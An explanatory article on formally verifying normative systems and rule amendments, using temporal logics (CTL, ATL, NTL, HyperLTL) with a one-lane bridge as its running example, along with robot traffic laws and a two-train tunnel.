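# Verifying changes to normative systems: which guarantees survive when rules are amended

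## Rules as limits on behaviour, and what an amendment can break

A normative system is a set of rules, called norms, that forbid, require or permit some behaviour. Examples include a traffic code and the rule book of an electronic marketplace that requires traders to register before they exchange goods. Verifying a normative system means proving, usually with a computer program, that behaviour within the rules has some property the designers wanted, such as that vehicles never collide or that everyone who waits gets served. The proof applies to the rules as they stood when it was made. When legislators, engineers or managers later add, relax, remove or replace rules, someone has to find out which guarantees still hold. The study of this problem draws on temporal logic, automated verification and the theory of multi-agent systems, in which several programs, robots or people act side by side.

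Around 1990, computer scientists began to treat such rules as something to calculate with. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a preliminary account of "social laws" for artificial agents in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). They presented the full theory in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) and credited the underlying idea to earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz. One setting they considered was a university building with about a hundred mobile robots programmed by different people. If a single programmer were responsible for all of them, every new robot could mean reprogramming the rest. Without any rules, the robots would have to negotiate at every encounter or appeal to an overloaded controller. A law such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents head-on collisions without these problems, as long as every robot obeys it. Shoham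 and Tennenholtz wanted designers to work out such laws offline, before the robots start moving, and to leave each robot enough freedom to reach its own goals efficiently.

### A one-lane bridge

Any proof about rules needs a model of the behaviour that the rules limit. The usual model is a transition system. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe it in a survey in the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Villata, 2018). It consists of states, which are snapshots of everything relevant at one moment, and transitions, which are the possible steps from one state to the next. One of the states is the initial state. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which a transition leads from each state to the next. Paths are infinite because systems such as traffic or trading have no planned last step, so every state must have at least one transition leading out of it.

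Suppose that two vehicles, A and B, share a single-lane bridge. Each vehicle repeats a fixed cycle of being away (a), waiting at the bridge (w) and being on it (b). A state is a pair such as (w,b), in which A waits while B is on the bridge, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. Only one vehicle moves per step, so each state has two transitions, one per vehicle, which makes 18 transitions in total. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, build their models in the same way and label each transition with the agent that causes it. They note that allowing only one agent to move at a time simplifies the presentation but is not essential. Both vehicles start away, in (a,a). Nothing physical in the model prevents a collision, the state (b,b), which the vehicles can reach in four steps through the sequence (a,a), (w,a), (b,a), (b,w), (b,b).

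Now suppose a base rule forbids a vehicle to enter the bridge while the other is on it. In the simplest formal model, a normative system is the set of transitions it forbids. This rule forbids two transitions, from (w,b) to (b,b) and from (b,w) to (b,b). Sixteen transitions stay legal, and a legal path uses only those. Since the two forbidden transitions were the only ways into (b,b), no legal path from (a,a) reaches it, but the other 8 states remain reachable. The model also covers obligations, because requiring one step in a state means forbidding the alternatives. A permission removes transitions from the forbidden set.

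Some rules are harder to express as a set of forbidden transitions. The survey in Villata's issue sorts norms by whether they concern states (no parking here), single actions, or whole stretches of behaviour (pay within seven days of the invoice). One can forbid a state by forbidding every transition into it. But whether a transition breaks a rule about a stretch of behaviour depends on what happened earlier. "First come, first served" is such a rule. In (w,w) both vehicles wait, but the state does not record which arrived first, so no set of forbidden transitions can express the rule. The modeller has to split (w,w) into two states, one for each order of arrival, and then forbid one transition from each.

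A set of forbidden transitions can also forbid too much. Suppose the politeness rule "do not enter while the other vehicle is waiting" is added to the base rule. In (w,w) the only possible moves are A's entry and B's entry, and the politeness rule forbids both, so obedient drivers are stuck there forever. The requirement of reasonableness excludes such rules because it says that the norms must leave at least one legal step in every state. Ågotnes and colleagues include it in their definition of a normative system. In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan require only that the norms leave at least one path through the system as a whole. The base rule passes the stricter test, because in (w,b) and (b,w), where it forbids an entry, the vehicle on the bridge may still leave. But reasonableness does not guarantee that each vehicle can cross. A rule that bars A from the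 bridge altogether is also reasonable, because B can keep crossing.

### Regimentation and enforcement

Deleting a transition from a model is easier than keeping drivers from taking it. Regimentation makes the violation impossible, for example with a barrier that closes as soon as one vehicle is on the bridge, or software inside each vehicle that blocks the move. Enforcement leaves the violation possible but attaches a sanction, such as a fine backed by a camera. Alechina, Dastani and Logan add in their survey for Villata that an authority can also regiment a norm from outside, by ignoring a forbidden action or undoing its effects, and that sanctions work only where somebody can observe the violation. Regimentation takes autonomy away from the agents, while enforcement lets a driver decide that an emergency is worth the fine.

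With a barrier, the two forbidden transitions no longer exist, so a proof that the vehicles do not collide holds whatever the drivers choose to do. With a fine, all 18 transitions still exist, and the same proof establishes only that the vehicles do not collide as long as both comply. According to Ågotnes and colleagues, non-compliance can be accidental, as when a message fails and some participants never learn of the rules; rational, when following the norm is not in someone's interest; or deliberately irrational, as with a computer virus. Accidental non-compliance matters especially when rules change, because a driver who missed the announcement is still following the old ones.

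### What a model checker takes in and returns

Verification also needs a precise language for the properties. Temporal logic offers four operators that describe a path as seen from its first state:

- *next p*: p holds one step later;
- *always p*: p holds in every state of the path, including the first;
- *eventually p*: p holds in at least one state, possibly the first;
- *p until q*: q holds in some state, and p holds in every state before that one.

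Most states allow more than one continuation, so a claim about a state must also specify which paths it covers. The path quantifier *on all paths* means that the claim must hold on every path starting at that state, while *on some path* means that it must hold on at least one. Computation tree logic (CTL), a widely used logic with these quantifiers, puts one directly before every operator. Its formulas abbreviate the quantifiers to A and E (this A is not the vehicle) and the operators to X, G, F and U. Normative temporal logic, a relative of CTL, attaches the name of a rule set to the quantifier.

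Under the base rule, "on all paths, always not (b,b)" is true in (a,a). In (w,b), "on all paths, next B is away" is true because the only legal step is for B to leave. "On all paths, eventually A is on the bridge" is false in (a,a), since A may stay away forever while B goes round. The nested formula "on all paths, always: if A is waiting, then on some path, eventually A is on the bridge" is true, so a waiting A never loses the chance to cross. This is weaker than a guarantee that A will cross, which is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). The absence of collisions is a safety property (something bad never happens).

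A model checker is a program that decides such questions by exhaustive search. The version that Alechina and colleagues define for norms takes a transition system with its initial state, a finite set of norms and a formula. It returns true if the formula holds in the initial state once the norms are in place, and false otherwise. Many model checkers also return a counterexample when a claim about all paths fails. For example, the claim that a waiting A eventually gets across on all paths is false. A counterexample is the path that runs from (a,a) to (w,a) and then repeats (w,w), (w,b), (w,a) forever, so that B keeps crossing while A waits.

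The search for a possible collision is short enough to do by hand. It starts by marking (b,b), then repeatedly marks every state that has a legal step into a marked state, until no new states turn up. Without any rule, round one adds (w,b) and (b,w), round two adds (a,b), (w,w) and (b,a), round three adds (a,w) and (w,a), and round four adds (a,a), so a collision is possible from the initial state (a,a). With the base rule in force, no legal step leads into (b,b), so round one adds nothing and the search ends with (a,a) unmarked. This procedure covers all of the infinitely many legal paths, whereas a simulation, however long, covers only some of them. Checking CTL formulas takes polynomial time, as Ågotnes and colleagues note.

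### Kinds of amendment

An amendment is any change to a normative system. On the bridge the main kinds look like this, starting each time from the base rule and from the state (a,a):

| Amendment | Forbidden transitions | Reachable states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | No collision |
| Add "A gives way when both wait" | 3 | 8 | No collision; in (w,w) only B may enter |
| Tighten the rule for A to "never enter" | 4 | 6 | No collision; A never crosses |
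| Weaken the rule by exempting A | 1 | 9 | Collision possible if A enters second |
| Drop the rule | 0 | 9 | Collision possible whoever enters second |
| Replace it by "do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away" | 4 | 5 | No collision; the vehicles never wait at the same time |

An amendment tightens a system if it forbids more transitions while keeping all the old prohibitions, and loosens it if it only removes prohibitions. The replacement in the last row does neither, because it drops both of the original forbidden transitions and adds four new ones. It prevents collisions in a different way, by keeping a vehicle out of the queue until the other one has gone.

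The wording of an amendment does not determine which kind it is. A new rule that forbids only what other rules already forbid changes nothing. A new permission can loosen the system even though it makes the rule book longer. In an example from the survey in Villata's issue, an explicit permission makes an exception to a general prohibition on using protected personal data.

### Why amendments need their own theory

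Shoham and Tennenholtz observed that social laws "need only be computed once", on the assumption that the characteristics of the system do not change. But norms typically change more often than the physical environment, according to Alechina and colleagues, who give this as a reason for modelling the two separately. The designer can then try different sets of rules on the same environment. Alechina and colleagues call adding a set of norms to an environment a normative update, and they regard checking whether an update will have its intended effect as a key problem. An amendment can fail to have that effect, but it can also achieve it and still break a guarantee that held before.

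In Shoham and Tennenholtz's 1995 example, robots move on an n by n grid. The first move after a stop takes c units of time and energy, where c is greater than 1, and all other moves take one unit. Under Traffic Law 2, robots keep to one-way lanes, yield at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and in certain places stop and wait for a fixed period. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that, if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, this law prevents collisions, and a trip that would take a lone robot t time units takes at most roughly t + 2n, with almost no extra energy on long trips.

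For robots that need little energy to restart, Shoham and Tennenholtz then drop the waiting period and call the result Traffic Law 3. This cuts the time for a trip to about c × t. With c = 1.5, a trip of n steps takes about 1.5n time units, compared with the old bound of 3n. But the waiting period had let a robot switch off its engine, which kept its energy use close to the minimum even when restarting took a lot of energy. The theorem that rules out collisions was proved for Law 2, and Shoham and Tennenholtz give no new argument that Law 3 prevents them.

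With 9 states, it is practical to rerun the whole check after every amendment. This takes much more computation as vehicles join, because each one triples the number of states. Ten vehicles on the same cycle make 59,049 states, and twenty make about 3.5 billion. If the proof was done by hand, like those for the robots, a person has to go through the argument again. Researchers therefore want to prove in advance which properties a given kind of amendment cannot break, so that only the others need a new check.

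## Which system-level goals can be written as formal properties

Rule-makers usually begin with goals in ordinary language, such as "the bridge is safe" or "nobody gets stuck". Someone has to turn such a goal into a formula before a model checker can test an amendment against it. The table shows five common classes of formula for the one-lane bridge, where onA means that vehicle A is on the bridge and waitA means that it is waiting. AG means "on all paths, always", AF means "on all paths, eventually" and EF means "on some path, eventually". The verdicts apply to the base rule (do not enter while the other vehicle is on the bridge), starting from (a,a).

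| Class | Formula | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG not (onA and onB) | The vehicles never collide | True |
| Liveness | AF onA | A eventually gets onto the bridge | False |
| Response | AG (if waitA then AF onA) | Whenever A waits, it eventually crosses | False |
| Possibility | EF onA | A has some way to get onto the bridge | True |
| Always still possible | AG EF onA | A never loses its chance to cross | True |

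### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport first described safety and liveness in 1977, for concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definition of liveness that researchers still use, along with a formal definition of safety. It treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A system has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

A property P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a sequence in P. In symbols, if σ is not in P, then for some i, the first i states of σ followed by any β are not in P either. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. Examples are a collision and a breach of "first come, first served", in which a later request is served before an earlier one. Some properties that require something good to happen are also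 safety properties. "A crosses within ten steps of starting to wait" is one, because ten steps of waiting without crossing violate it.

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. "A eventually gets onto the bridge" is a liveness property because no finite record can refute it. However long A has stayed away, it might still cross later. The good thing can also be a repeated event, as in "A crosses again and again, forever". A model checker can still refute a liveness claim about a particular system. In a finite model, it only has to find a finite stretch of behaviour that ends in a loop without the good thing.

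Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that is true at the start and that every legal step preserves, such as "at most one vehicle is on the bridge". To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity, such as the number of vehicles ahead in a queue, that keeps falling until the good thing happens and cannot fall forever.

Many goals combine safety and liveness. Suppose that B has priority for the first crossing, so A must stay off the bridge until B is on it. The *until* operator expresses this as "(not onA) until onB". The safety part is that A does not enter before B has, and the liveness part is that B eventually enters. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of infinite sequences is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

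Their proof uses topology, but the argument can also be made with finite beginnings. Let S contain every sequence all of whose finite beginnings have some continuation in P. S is a safety property because a sequence outside S has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every sequence with that beginning is outside S. Let L contain every sequence that is in P or outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. The sequences in both S and L are exactly those in P. For the priority rule, this construction gives "A does not enter before B has" as S and "eventually some vehicle is on the bridge" as L.

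A designer can therefore split a mixed goal and check each part with a method that suits it. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows that the split also exists for properties that assign each path a number instead of true or false. For response times, the safety part checks that the longest response stays within a permitted bound, and the liveness part tracks the average response time while that bound holds.

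Liveness goals need to be checked against each other as well as against the rules. "Eventually the bridge stays empty forever" and "vehicles keep crossing forever" are both liveness properties, and any finite history can be extended to satisfy either one, but no path satisfies both. Safety goals can conflict too, but the intersection of two safety properties is always a safety property, whereas Alpern and Schneider show that the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property.

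### Response properties and fairness assumptions

"Whoever waits eventually crosses" is a response property, which requires that each occurrence of a trigger eventually lead to a reaction. Under the base rule it fails because of the loop (w,w), (w,b), (w,a), in which B crosses repeatedly while A waits. A designer may consider this loop unrealistic, since A had many chances to enter and a real driver would eventually take one. A fairness assumption, in the scheduling sense of "fairness", excludes such paths from the check.

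*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) distinguishes weak from strong fairness. Weak fairness excludes paths on which, from some point on, a step is always available but never taken. Strong fairness also excludes paths on which a step is available infinitely often, even with interruptions, but taken only finitely often. In the bridge loop, A may enter in (w,w) and (w,a) but not in (w,b), so its opportunity keeps being interrupted. Weak fairness therefore allows the loop, but strong fairness excludes it and makes the response property true.

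A fairness assumption cannot hide a violation of a safety property. As Alur and colleagues note, every finite beginning of a path has a fair continuation, so if a collision can happen, it happens on some fair path. But liveness results depend on the fairness assumption, and the rule book doesn't guarantee that assumption. If B's driver always pushes in first, a waiting A may never cross, even if the model checker found that A eventually does.

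A rule can sometimes make the fairness assumption unnecessary. Once (w,w) is split according to who arrived first, "first come, first served" guarantees that a waiting vehicle enters within four steps. The longest wait occurs when A arrives second: B enters, B leaves, B starts waiting again, and A enters. The model still assumes that one of the vehicles moves at every step, so B cannot break down on the bridge.

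### Possibility, and who can bring it about

Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) cannot express the freedom that Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted to leave their robots, because that freedom concerns what agents can do, while each LTL formula describes a single path. LTL has the operators *next*, *always*, *eventually* and *until* but no path quantifiers, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its paths do.

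No LTL formula is true of exactly those systems in which A has a way onto the bridge. The base rule leaves A a way, so such a formula would have to hold on every legal path, including the one on which A stays away forever while B goes round. A system with only that path would then also satisfy the formula, although A never crosses in it. A possibility property therefore needs the quantifier "on some path", which CTL provides. CTL*, a larger logic that the survey in Villata's issue also describes, contains both LTL and CTL.

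EF onA is a weak guarantee by itself, because it concerns only the initial state. If a rule permanently bars A from entering the bridge once B has crossed, EF onA is still true, because A can enter from (a,a) if it goes first. But AG EF onA is false, because A can never enter after B's first crossing.

Even AG EF onA allows the path on which A crosses to depend on B's cooperation. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur and colleagues introduced, can rule this out by naming the agents who must bring about an outcome. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩F p is true in a state if the agents in group G have strategies that make p eventually true whatever everyone else does. A strategy selects the agent's next move for every possible history so far. This is like a game in which, in each round, the members of G choose their moves before their opponents do, and the formula is true if G can win every time.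 If G contains all agents, ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ means "on some path", and if G is empty, it means "on all paths".

In an ATL model of the bridge, a scheduler chooses whose turn it is, and each vehicle always eventually gets another turn. On its turn, a vehicle either makes its next legal move or stays put. In (w,b), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F onA is false because B can park on the bridge. ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩F onA is true because B can leave and stay away until A has entered. If only a fine enforces the base rule, A can guarantee on its own that no collision happens, but only by staying off the bridge, because once A is on it, B might enter before A gets another turn.

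Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a protocol for shared computer memory, which engineers had verified with a CTL formula. The informal requirement was that no processor should be permanently blocked from reading or writing. The CTL formula established only that all the processors could cooperate to give one of them access, which they call collaborative possibility. The ATL version guarantees a processor access whatever the others do, which they call adversarial possibility.

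The stronger guarantee need not be much harder to check. Without fairness assumptions, the time needed to check an ATL formula grows linearly with the size of the game and the length of the formula. But this result assumes that agents see the whole state. If they have only partial information, like a driver who cannot see the far end of the bridge, the problem is in general undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves it in every case.

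### Goals that no single path can settle

A traffic authority might want at least 98% of waits to end within nine steps. No single wait can confirm or refute this, so the model needs probabilities. If every legal step in a state is equally likely, then from (w,w) the loop back to (w,w) with A still waiting has probability 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance that A is still waiting after three such rounds, or nine steps, is 1/64, about 1.6%, so the target is met from that state. If A is waiting, it eventually crosses with probability 1, but not on every path, because there is a path on which it waits forever. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) extends the definitions of safety and liveness to probabilistic systems and proves the corresponding decomposition theorem.

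Other goals require comparing paths. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of paths. A system satisfies it if the set of all the system's paths is one of those sets. Possibility properties are hyperproperties, because whether a system leaves A a way onto the bridge depends on which paths exist together. A limit on the mean waiting time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since quick runs can compensate for a slow one. A limit on the mean within each run can be checked one path at a time.

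A rule against discrimination can take the same form. Suppose that two applicants who differ only in a protected trait must get the same decision. The application that one person files, with its outcome, is one path, and nothing in it reveals how the twin application would have fared. LTL, CTL and CTL* refer to only one path at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduces HyperLTL, which names several paths and marks each basic statement with the path it belongs to. The rule then reads:

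The goal that a trait should not affect whether an application is granted can be written as a formal property over pairs of runs of the system, π and π′:

∀π ∀π′: if π and π′ start with the same application apart from the trait, then always (granted on π if and only if granted on π′).

Clarkson and Schneider discuss observational determinism, a security requirement with almost the same form. Under it, two runs that look alike at the start to a user without access to secrets must continue to look alike to that user. Here the protected trait takes the place of the secret.

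Two finite runs can refute the rule for applicants, so it is what Clarkson and Schneider call a 2-safety hyperproperty. They show that such a hyperproperty can be checked as an ordinary safety property on two copies of the system running side by side. The combined model is larger, with 81 states for two copies of the 9-state bridge. An amendment that only removes paths can also make some hyperproperties fail, although it cannot do this to a property of single paths.

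The formula may not capture what everyone means by "no discrimination". Someone else might want both groups to have the same acceptance rate. This is also a hyperproperty, but a system can satisfy either one without the other.

### What resists formalisation

The formula "AG not harm" is easy to write, but it is hard to decide in which states "harm" is true, and a model checker takes these labels as given. "Harm" and "reasonable" are open-textured terms, which means that people can dispute how they apply to cases nobody foresaw. If a rule book says that no driver should wait unreasonably long, people may agree that two steps are acceptable and two hundred are not, but disagree about fifteen. They may also want the answer to depend on the weather or on who is waiting. Courts can settle such questions case by case, but whoever labels the states must settle them for every state in advance.

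The state may omit relevant facts. The bridge model does not record whether A is an ambulance or whether the queue behind A blocks a junction. Two situations that differ only in these respects are the same state, so no formula about the model can distinguish them. A modeller can split the states to add a distinction, as for "first come, first served", but only if someone has thought of it.

Goals can also be incomplete because people leave out what they take for granted. A permanently closed bridge satisfies the goal that vehicles never collide, so the designer adds that vehicles must be able to cross, and may later discover another omission. Lamport similarly observes in *Session 9 Liveness* that a program trivially satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever enters its critical section, the part reserved for one process at a time. No proof can establish that the list of goals is complete,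 because a proof can only relate precise statements, and the original intention is not stated precisely. Alpern and Schneider acknowledged a similar limit on their own work, since the notions of a "good thing" and a "bad thing" are not well defined. Researchers also dispute whether temporal logic suits legal duties at all.

A vague goal is usually formalized by replacing it with a measurable proxy, such as "no vehicle waits more than ten steps" for "no vehicle waits unreasonably long". The proxy makes the check possible and gives everyone the same test, but it also changes the goal. Clarkson and Schneider describe a service whose mean response time over all runs must stay below one second. Capping the longest response in each run instead turns the requirement into a safety property, which is easier to verify. With a cap of one second, the check rejects a service that usually answers in half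 a second and very rarely takes five. With a cap of three seconds, it accepts a service that always takes 2.9 seconds, nearly three times the limit on the mean.

An amendment can also improve the proxy without improving what it stands for. Suppose the authority measures waiting time and replaces the base rule with "do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away". When A starts waiting, B is away and may not join the queue, so A enters at the next step. Every wait now lasts one step, and "whoever waits eventually crosses" is true without any fairness assumption. But B can keep going round in a way that never lets A start waiting, and the authority doesn't measure this delay because it occurs before A joins the queue.

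### Formulas that are true because nothing happens

An if-then formula is vacuously true when its "if" part never occurs. For example, if a norm that forbids A from ever starting to wait is added to the base rule, the response property "whenever A waits, it eventually crosses" changes from false to true, because A never waits. The model checker returns the same verdict as it would for a well-run bridge, although A has lost all access.

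Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. For the response property, the check replaces "A eventually crosses" with "false", which leaves "A never waits". If this stronger formula also passes, the original result is no evidence that waiting vehicles get across. Replacing the condition "A waits" with "true" tests whether A gets onto the bridge again and again even without the condition. Each replacement requires another run of the model checker. Purandare and Somenzi credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending vacuity detection to more expressive ones.

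For a single if-then rule, designers can also check directly whether the trigger can occur, using the possibility property EF waitA. The property fails if A is never allowed to start waiting. It holds under the rule that keeps vehicles out of the queue, so neither this test nor the replacement by "false" reveals the delay on the road before the queue.

A vacuous result often points to a mistake in the model, in the assumptions about its environment or in the formula, according to Purandare and Somenzi. But a formula can also be vacuously true for a good reason. "Whenever the vehicles collide, an alarm eventually sounds" is vacuously true under the base rule because the vehicles never collide. If an amendment later exempts A from the base rule, collisions become possible, and whether the formula is true then depends on whether the alarm works.

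## Normative temporal logic, which states what holds under each rule set

In CTL the rules are part of the model, so no single formula can compare two rule sets. For example, exempting vehicle A from the base rule makes a collision possible, but the CTL formula for the goal, AG not (onA and onB), is the same before and after the amendment. Normative temporal logic (NTL) makes the comparison possible by naming a rule set in every quantifier. *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) introduced NTL, and *A temporal logic of normative systems* (2009), by the same group, gives a longer account.

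### Obligatory and permissible

An NTL formula contains names of normative systems. An interpretation assigns each name a set of forbidden transitions that meets the reasonableness requirement. For a rule set n, two quantifiers take the place of CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path":

- O_n ("it is obligatory under n that") is true in a state if what follows holds on every path from there that is legal under n;
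- P_n ("it is permissible under n that") is true in a state if what follows holds on at least one such path.

As in CTL, a temporal operator must come directly after the quantifier. "O_n next p" is true in a state if p holds one step later on every n-legal path from there. The two quantifiers are duals, so "O_n always p" means the same as "not P_n eventually not p". The rules require p to hold at all times exactly when they permit no path on which p fails.

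The symbol ∅ names the empty system, which forbids nothing. Every path is legal under it, so O_∅ is CTL's A and P_∅ is CTL's E. CTL is therefore the part of NTL that mentions only the empty system.

"Obligatory" has a broader meaning in NTL than in ordinary speech. It covers whatever will happen if everyone complies, whether or not any norm explicitly requires it. In (w,b), for example, "O_base next B is away" is true because B's departure is the only legal step, although the base rule doesn't explicitly require B to leave.

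### A changeover on the bridge

Suppose that the authority replaces the base rule with "do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away". Call the base rule *old* and its replacement *new*. From an empty road both are safe, since "O_old always not (onA and onB)" and "O_new always not (onA and onB)" are both true in (a,a). But the following formula, which names both rule sets, is also true there:

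P_old eventually P_new next (onA and onB)

The inner part, "P_new next (onA and onB)", is true in (w,b) and (b,w), because the new rule no longer forbids a vehicle from entering an occupied bridge. The outer part requires a path that is legal under *old* and reaches one of these states. The path (a,a), (a,w), (a,b), (w,b) meets this requirement. In it, B starts waiting, B enters the bridge, and then A starts waiting. If the new rule comes into force at that moment, A may legally drive onto the bridge and hit B.

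In the example, each nested quantifier uses only the rule set it names, so *old* no longer restricts anything once the inner quantifier applies. A designer can therefore check whether a changeover is safe at any moment with the formula "O_old always O_new always not (onA and onB)". The formula is false if the new rule replaces the base rule, but true if the authority adds the new rule and keeps the base rule.

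### What carries over from one rule set to another

For every rule set n, the following implications hold in every state:

inevitable (A) → obligatory under n (O_n) → permissible under n (P_n) → possible (E)

None of the arrows can be reversed. In (w,b), it is inevitable that A will not be away after the next step, since A either enters or goes on waiting. It is obligatory under the base rule that B will be away, but not inevitable, because A could break the rule. In (w,w), it is permissible but not obligatory that A will be on the bridge next. A collision in the step after (w,b) is possible but not permissible. The middle arrow depends on reasonableness, because if a state had no legal path, everything would be obligatory there and nothing permissible.

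The monotonicity result is that if n1 forbids a subset of the transitions that n2 forbids, then whatever is obligatory under n1 is obligatory under n2, and whatever is permissible under n2 is permissible under n1. This holds because every path that is legal under n2 is also legal under n1. A statement that holds on all n1-legal paths therefore holds on all n2-legal ones, and an n2-legal path that makes a statement true is also available under n1. So adding "A gives way when both wait" to the base rule preserves the absence of collisions without a new check. Permissions carry over only from the stricter system to the base rule. In (w,w), for example, the base rule permits A to enter next, but the stricter system does not. The result also leaves the rule-set names inside a nested formula unchanged, which limits its use for goals with several quantifiers.

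Normative systems are sets of forbidden transitions, so designers can combine them by union or intersection. The union of two systems forbids whatever either one forbids, and the intersection forbids only what both forbid. By monotonicity, an obligation under either system is also an obligation under the union, and a permission under either is also a permission under the intersection. The base rule and its replacement each prevent collisions from (a,a), but they have no forbidden transition in common, so their intersection is the empty system, which guarantees only what is inevitable without any rules.

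The union of two reasonable normative systems can be unreasonable. "A gives way when both wait" and "B gives way when both wait" are each reasonable, but together they forbid both moves out of (w,w), as the politeness rule did. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) therefore warn in *The Simple Normative Systems Language* that anyone combining systems must take care that the result is still reasonable.

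The axioms of NTL mostly repeat those of CTL, once for each rule set. One of them unfolds *until* by a step, so that "P_n (p until q)" is true exactly if either q is true now, or p is true now and some legal step leads to a state where "P_n (p until q)" is true. Two more axioms, the first and last arrows of the chain, connect each rule set to the empty one. In the lecture slides *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ågotnes (2011) explains the last arrow by saying that a normative system cannot make possible what was not possible in nature.

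The axiom system is sound and complete, meaning that it derives exactly the formulas that are true in every model under every interpretation. The completeness proof takes one rule set at a time and treats statements about the others as atomic propositions, so that the completeness theorem for CTL supplies a model. It then expands each state of that model in the same way for the next rule set and joins the resulting models.

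### The relation to standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds a single operator O, read as "it is obligatory that", and three principles to ordinary logic. If it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory. A contradiction is never obligatory. Whatever is provable is obligatory.

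According to Ågotnes, an obligation in NTL differs in that it always belongs to a particular rule set and always refers to time, which the conventional logic leaves out. To compare the two logics, one can read the conventional "O p" as either "O_n always p" or "O_n next p", and all three principles hold on both readings. NTL therefore also inherits what many people find odd about the conventional logic, such as the obligation to bring about logical truths.

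The names matter most when rules conflict. In standard deontic logic, "p is obligatory" and "not p is obligatory" cannot both be true. NTL excludes such a conflict within one rule set, because rule sets must be reasonable, but allows it between two. Suppose an authority keeps the base rule and changes "A gives way when both wait" to "B gives way when both wait". In (w,w), the earlier rules then make it obligatory that B is on the bridge next, and the later rules make it obligatory that B is not. A designer can search for states with such conflicts before announcing the change.

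### Two trains and a tunnel

In the logic's worked example, an eastern and a western train share a tunnel, and a controller sets a light for each. Under the controller norm, the controller turns a train's light green only if that train is waiting and the other is not. Under the entry norm, trains enter only on green. The goal is that the two trains are never in the tunnel at the same time.

The union of the two norms makes it obligatory that a crash never occurs. Neither norm does this alone, so a designer who tested them one by one would reject both. A train may run a red light if only the controller norm is in force, and the controller may show green to both trains if only the entry norm is.

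Nested formulas about the tunnel describe changes during operation:

- P_entry eventually P_both next crash. If only the entry norm has applied so far, the trains can reach a state in which even both norms together permit a crash in the next step. Once both trains are waiting at green lights, the controller norm comes too late.
- P_both eventually P_controller next crash. After a period of full compliance with both norms, dropping the entry norm can permit a crash in the next step.
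- O_both always O_entry next not crash. Dropping the controller norm after such a period never permits a crash in the very next step.

The last formula covers only one step. The entry norm alone permits a crash in the long run, so the controller can still cause one later by turning both lights green.

### Writing rules as conditions that disable actions

Most real systems have too many states to list by hand. A system with n true-or-false variables can have 2^n states, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. Designers therefore write a short program that generates the model. In the Simple Reactive Modules Language, each agent is a module with a set of guarded commands. A command has a label, a condition under which the agent may choose it, and new values for some of the agent's variables.

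The Simple Normative Systems Language, which Ågotnes and colleagues define on top of this, describes a rule set by lines of the form "condition disables labels". Whenever the condition is true, the commands with those labels are illegal. The base rule looks like this:

```
normative-system base
  onB disables A-enter
  onA disables B-enter
```

The program for the vehicles is in a separate file, so an amendment does not change it. A rule set is reasonable only if, in each state, every agent has at least one available command that is not disabled.

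All modules in this language move at once, but only one vehicle moves per step in the bridge model, so the modeller has to add a variable that records whose turn it is. Without it, A and B could both enter from (w,w) in the same round, since neither is on the bridge yet, and the two lines above would not prevent the collision.

A larger example is a circular road with two lanes, where cars and taxis move up to one position per step and ambulances up to two. One norm gives ambulances priority, another keeps cars out of the priority lane, and a third makes a vehicle on the left lane give way to one beside it on the right. Without norms, crashes can happen. With one ambulance, the three norms together prevent them. With several ambulances and at least one free position, two vehicles can occupy the same place under the first two norms alone. With no ambulances, the give-way norm is enough to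 prevent crashes. A guarantee proved for one mix of vehicles may fail for another, even if the rules stay the same.

To apply the monotonicity result, a designer has to know that one rule set is at least as liberal as another, meaning that in every reachable state it allows every command the other allows. If someone has listed the forbidden transitions, the designer only has to compare two sets. For rule sets written in the symbolic language, Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input. Solving such a problem may take exponential time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

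For any system and any claim p about its states, the proof of hardness compares a rule set that disables some command whenever p is false with one that never disables that command. The two are equivalent exactly when p is true in every reachable state, so comparing two one-line rule sets can require a search of the whole state space.

The comparison is still easy for many amendments. Adding a line can only disable more commands, so it never makes the system more permissive. The search becomes necessary when someone rewrites the conditions. In the worst case, it is as hard as checking a goal under the new rules from scratch, so it is worthwhile mainly when one comparison covers many goals.

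### Four model-checking problems

The problem of checking an NTL formula depends on how the modeller describes the system and whether the rule sets named in the formula are already known.

| Description of the system | Rule sets given | Rule sets to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list of states and transitions | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Symbolic program | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-hard |

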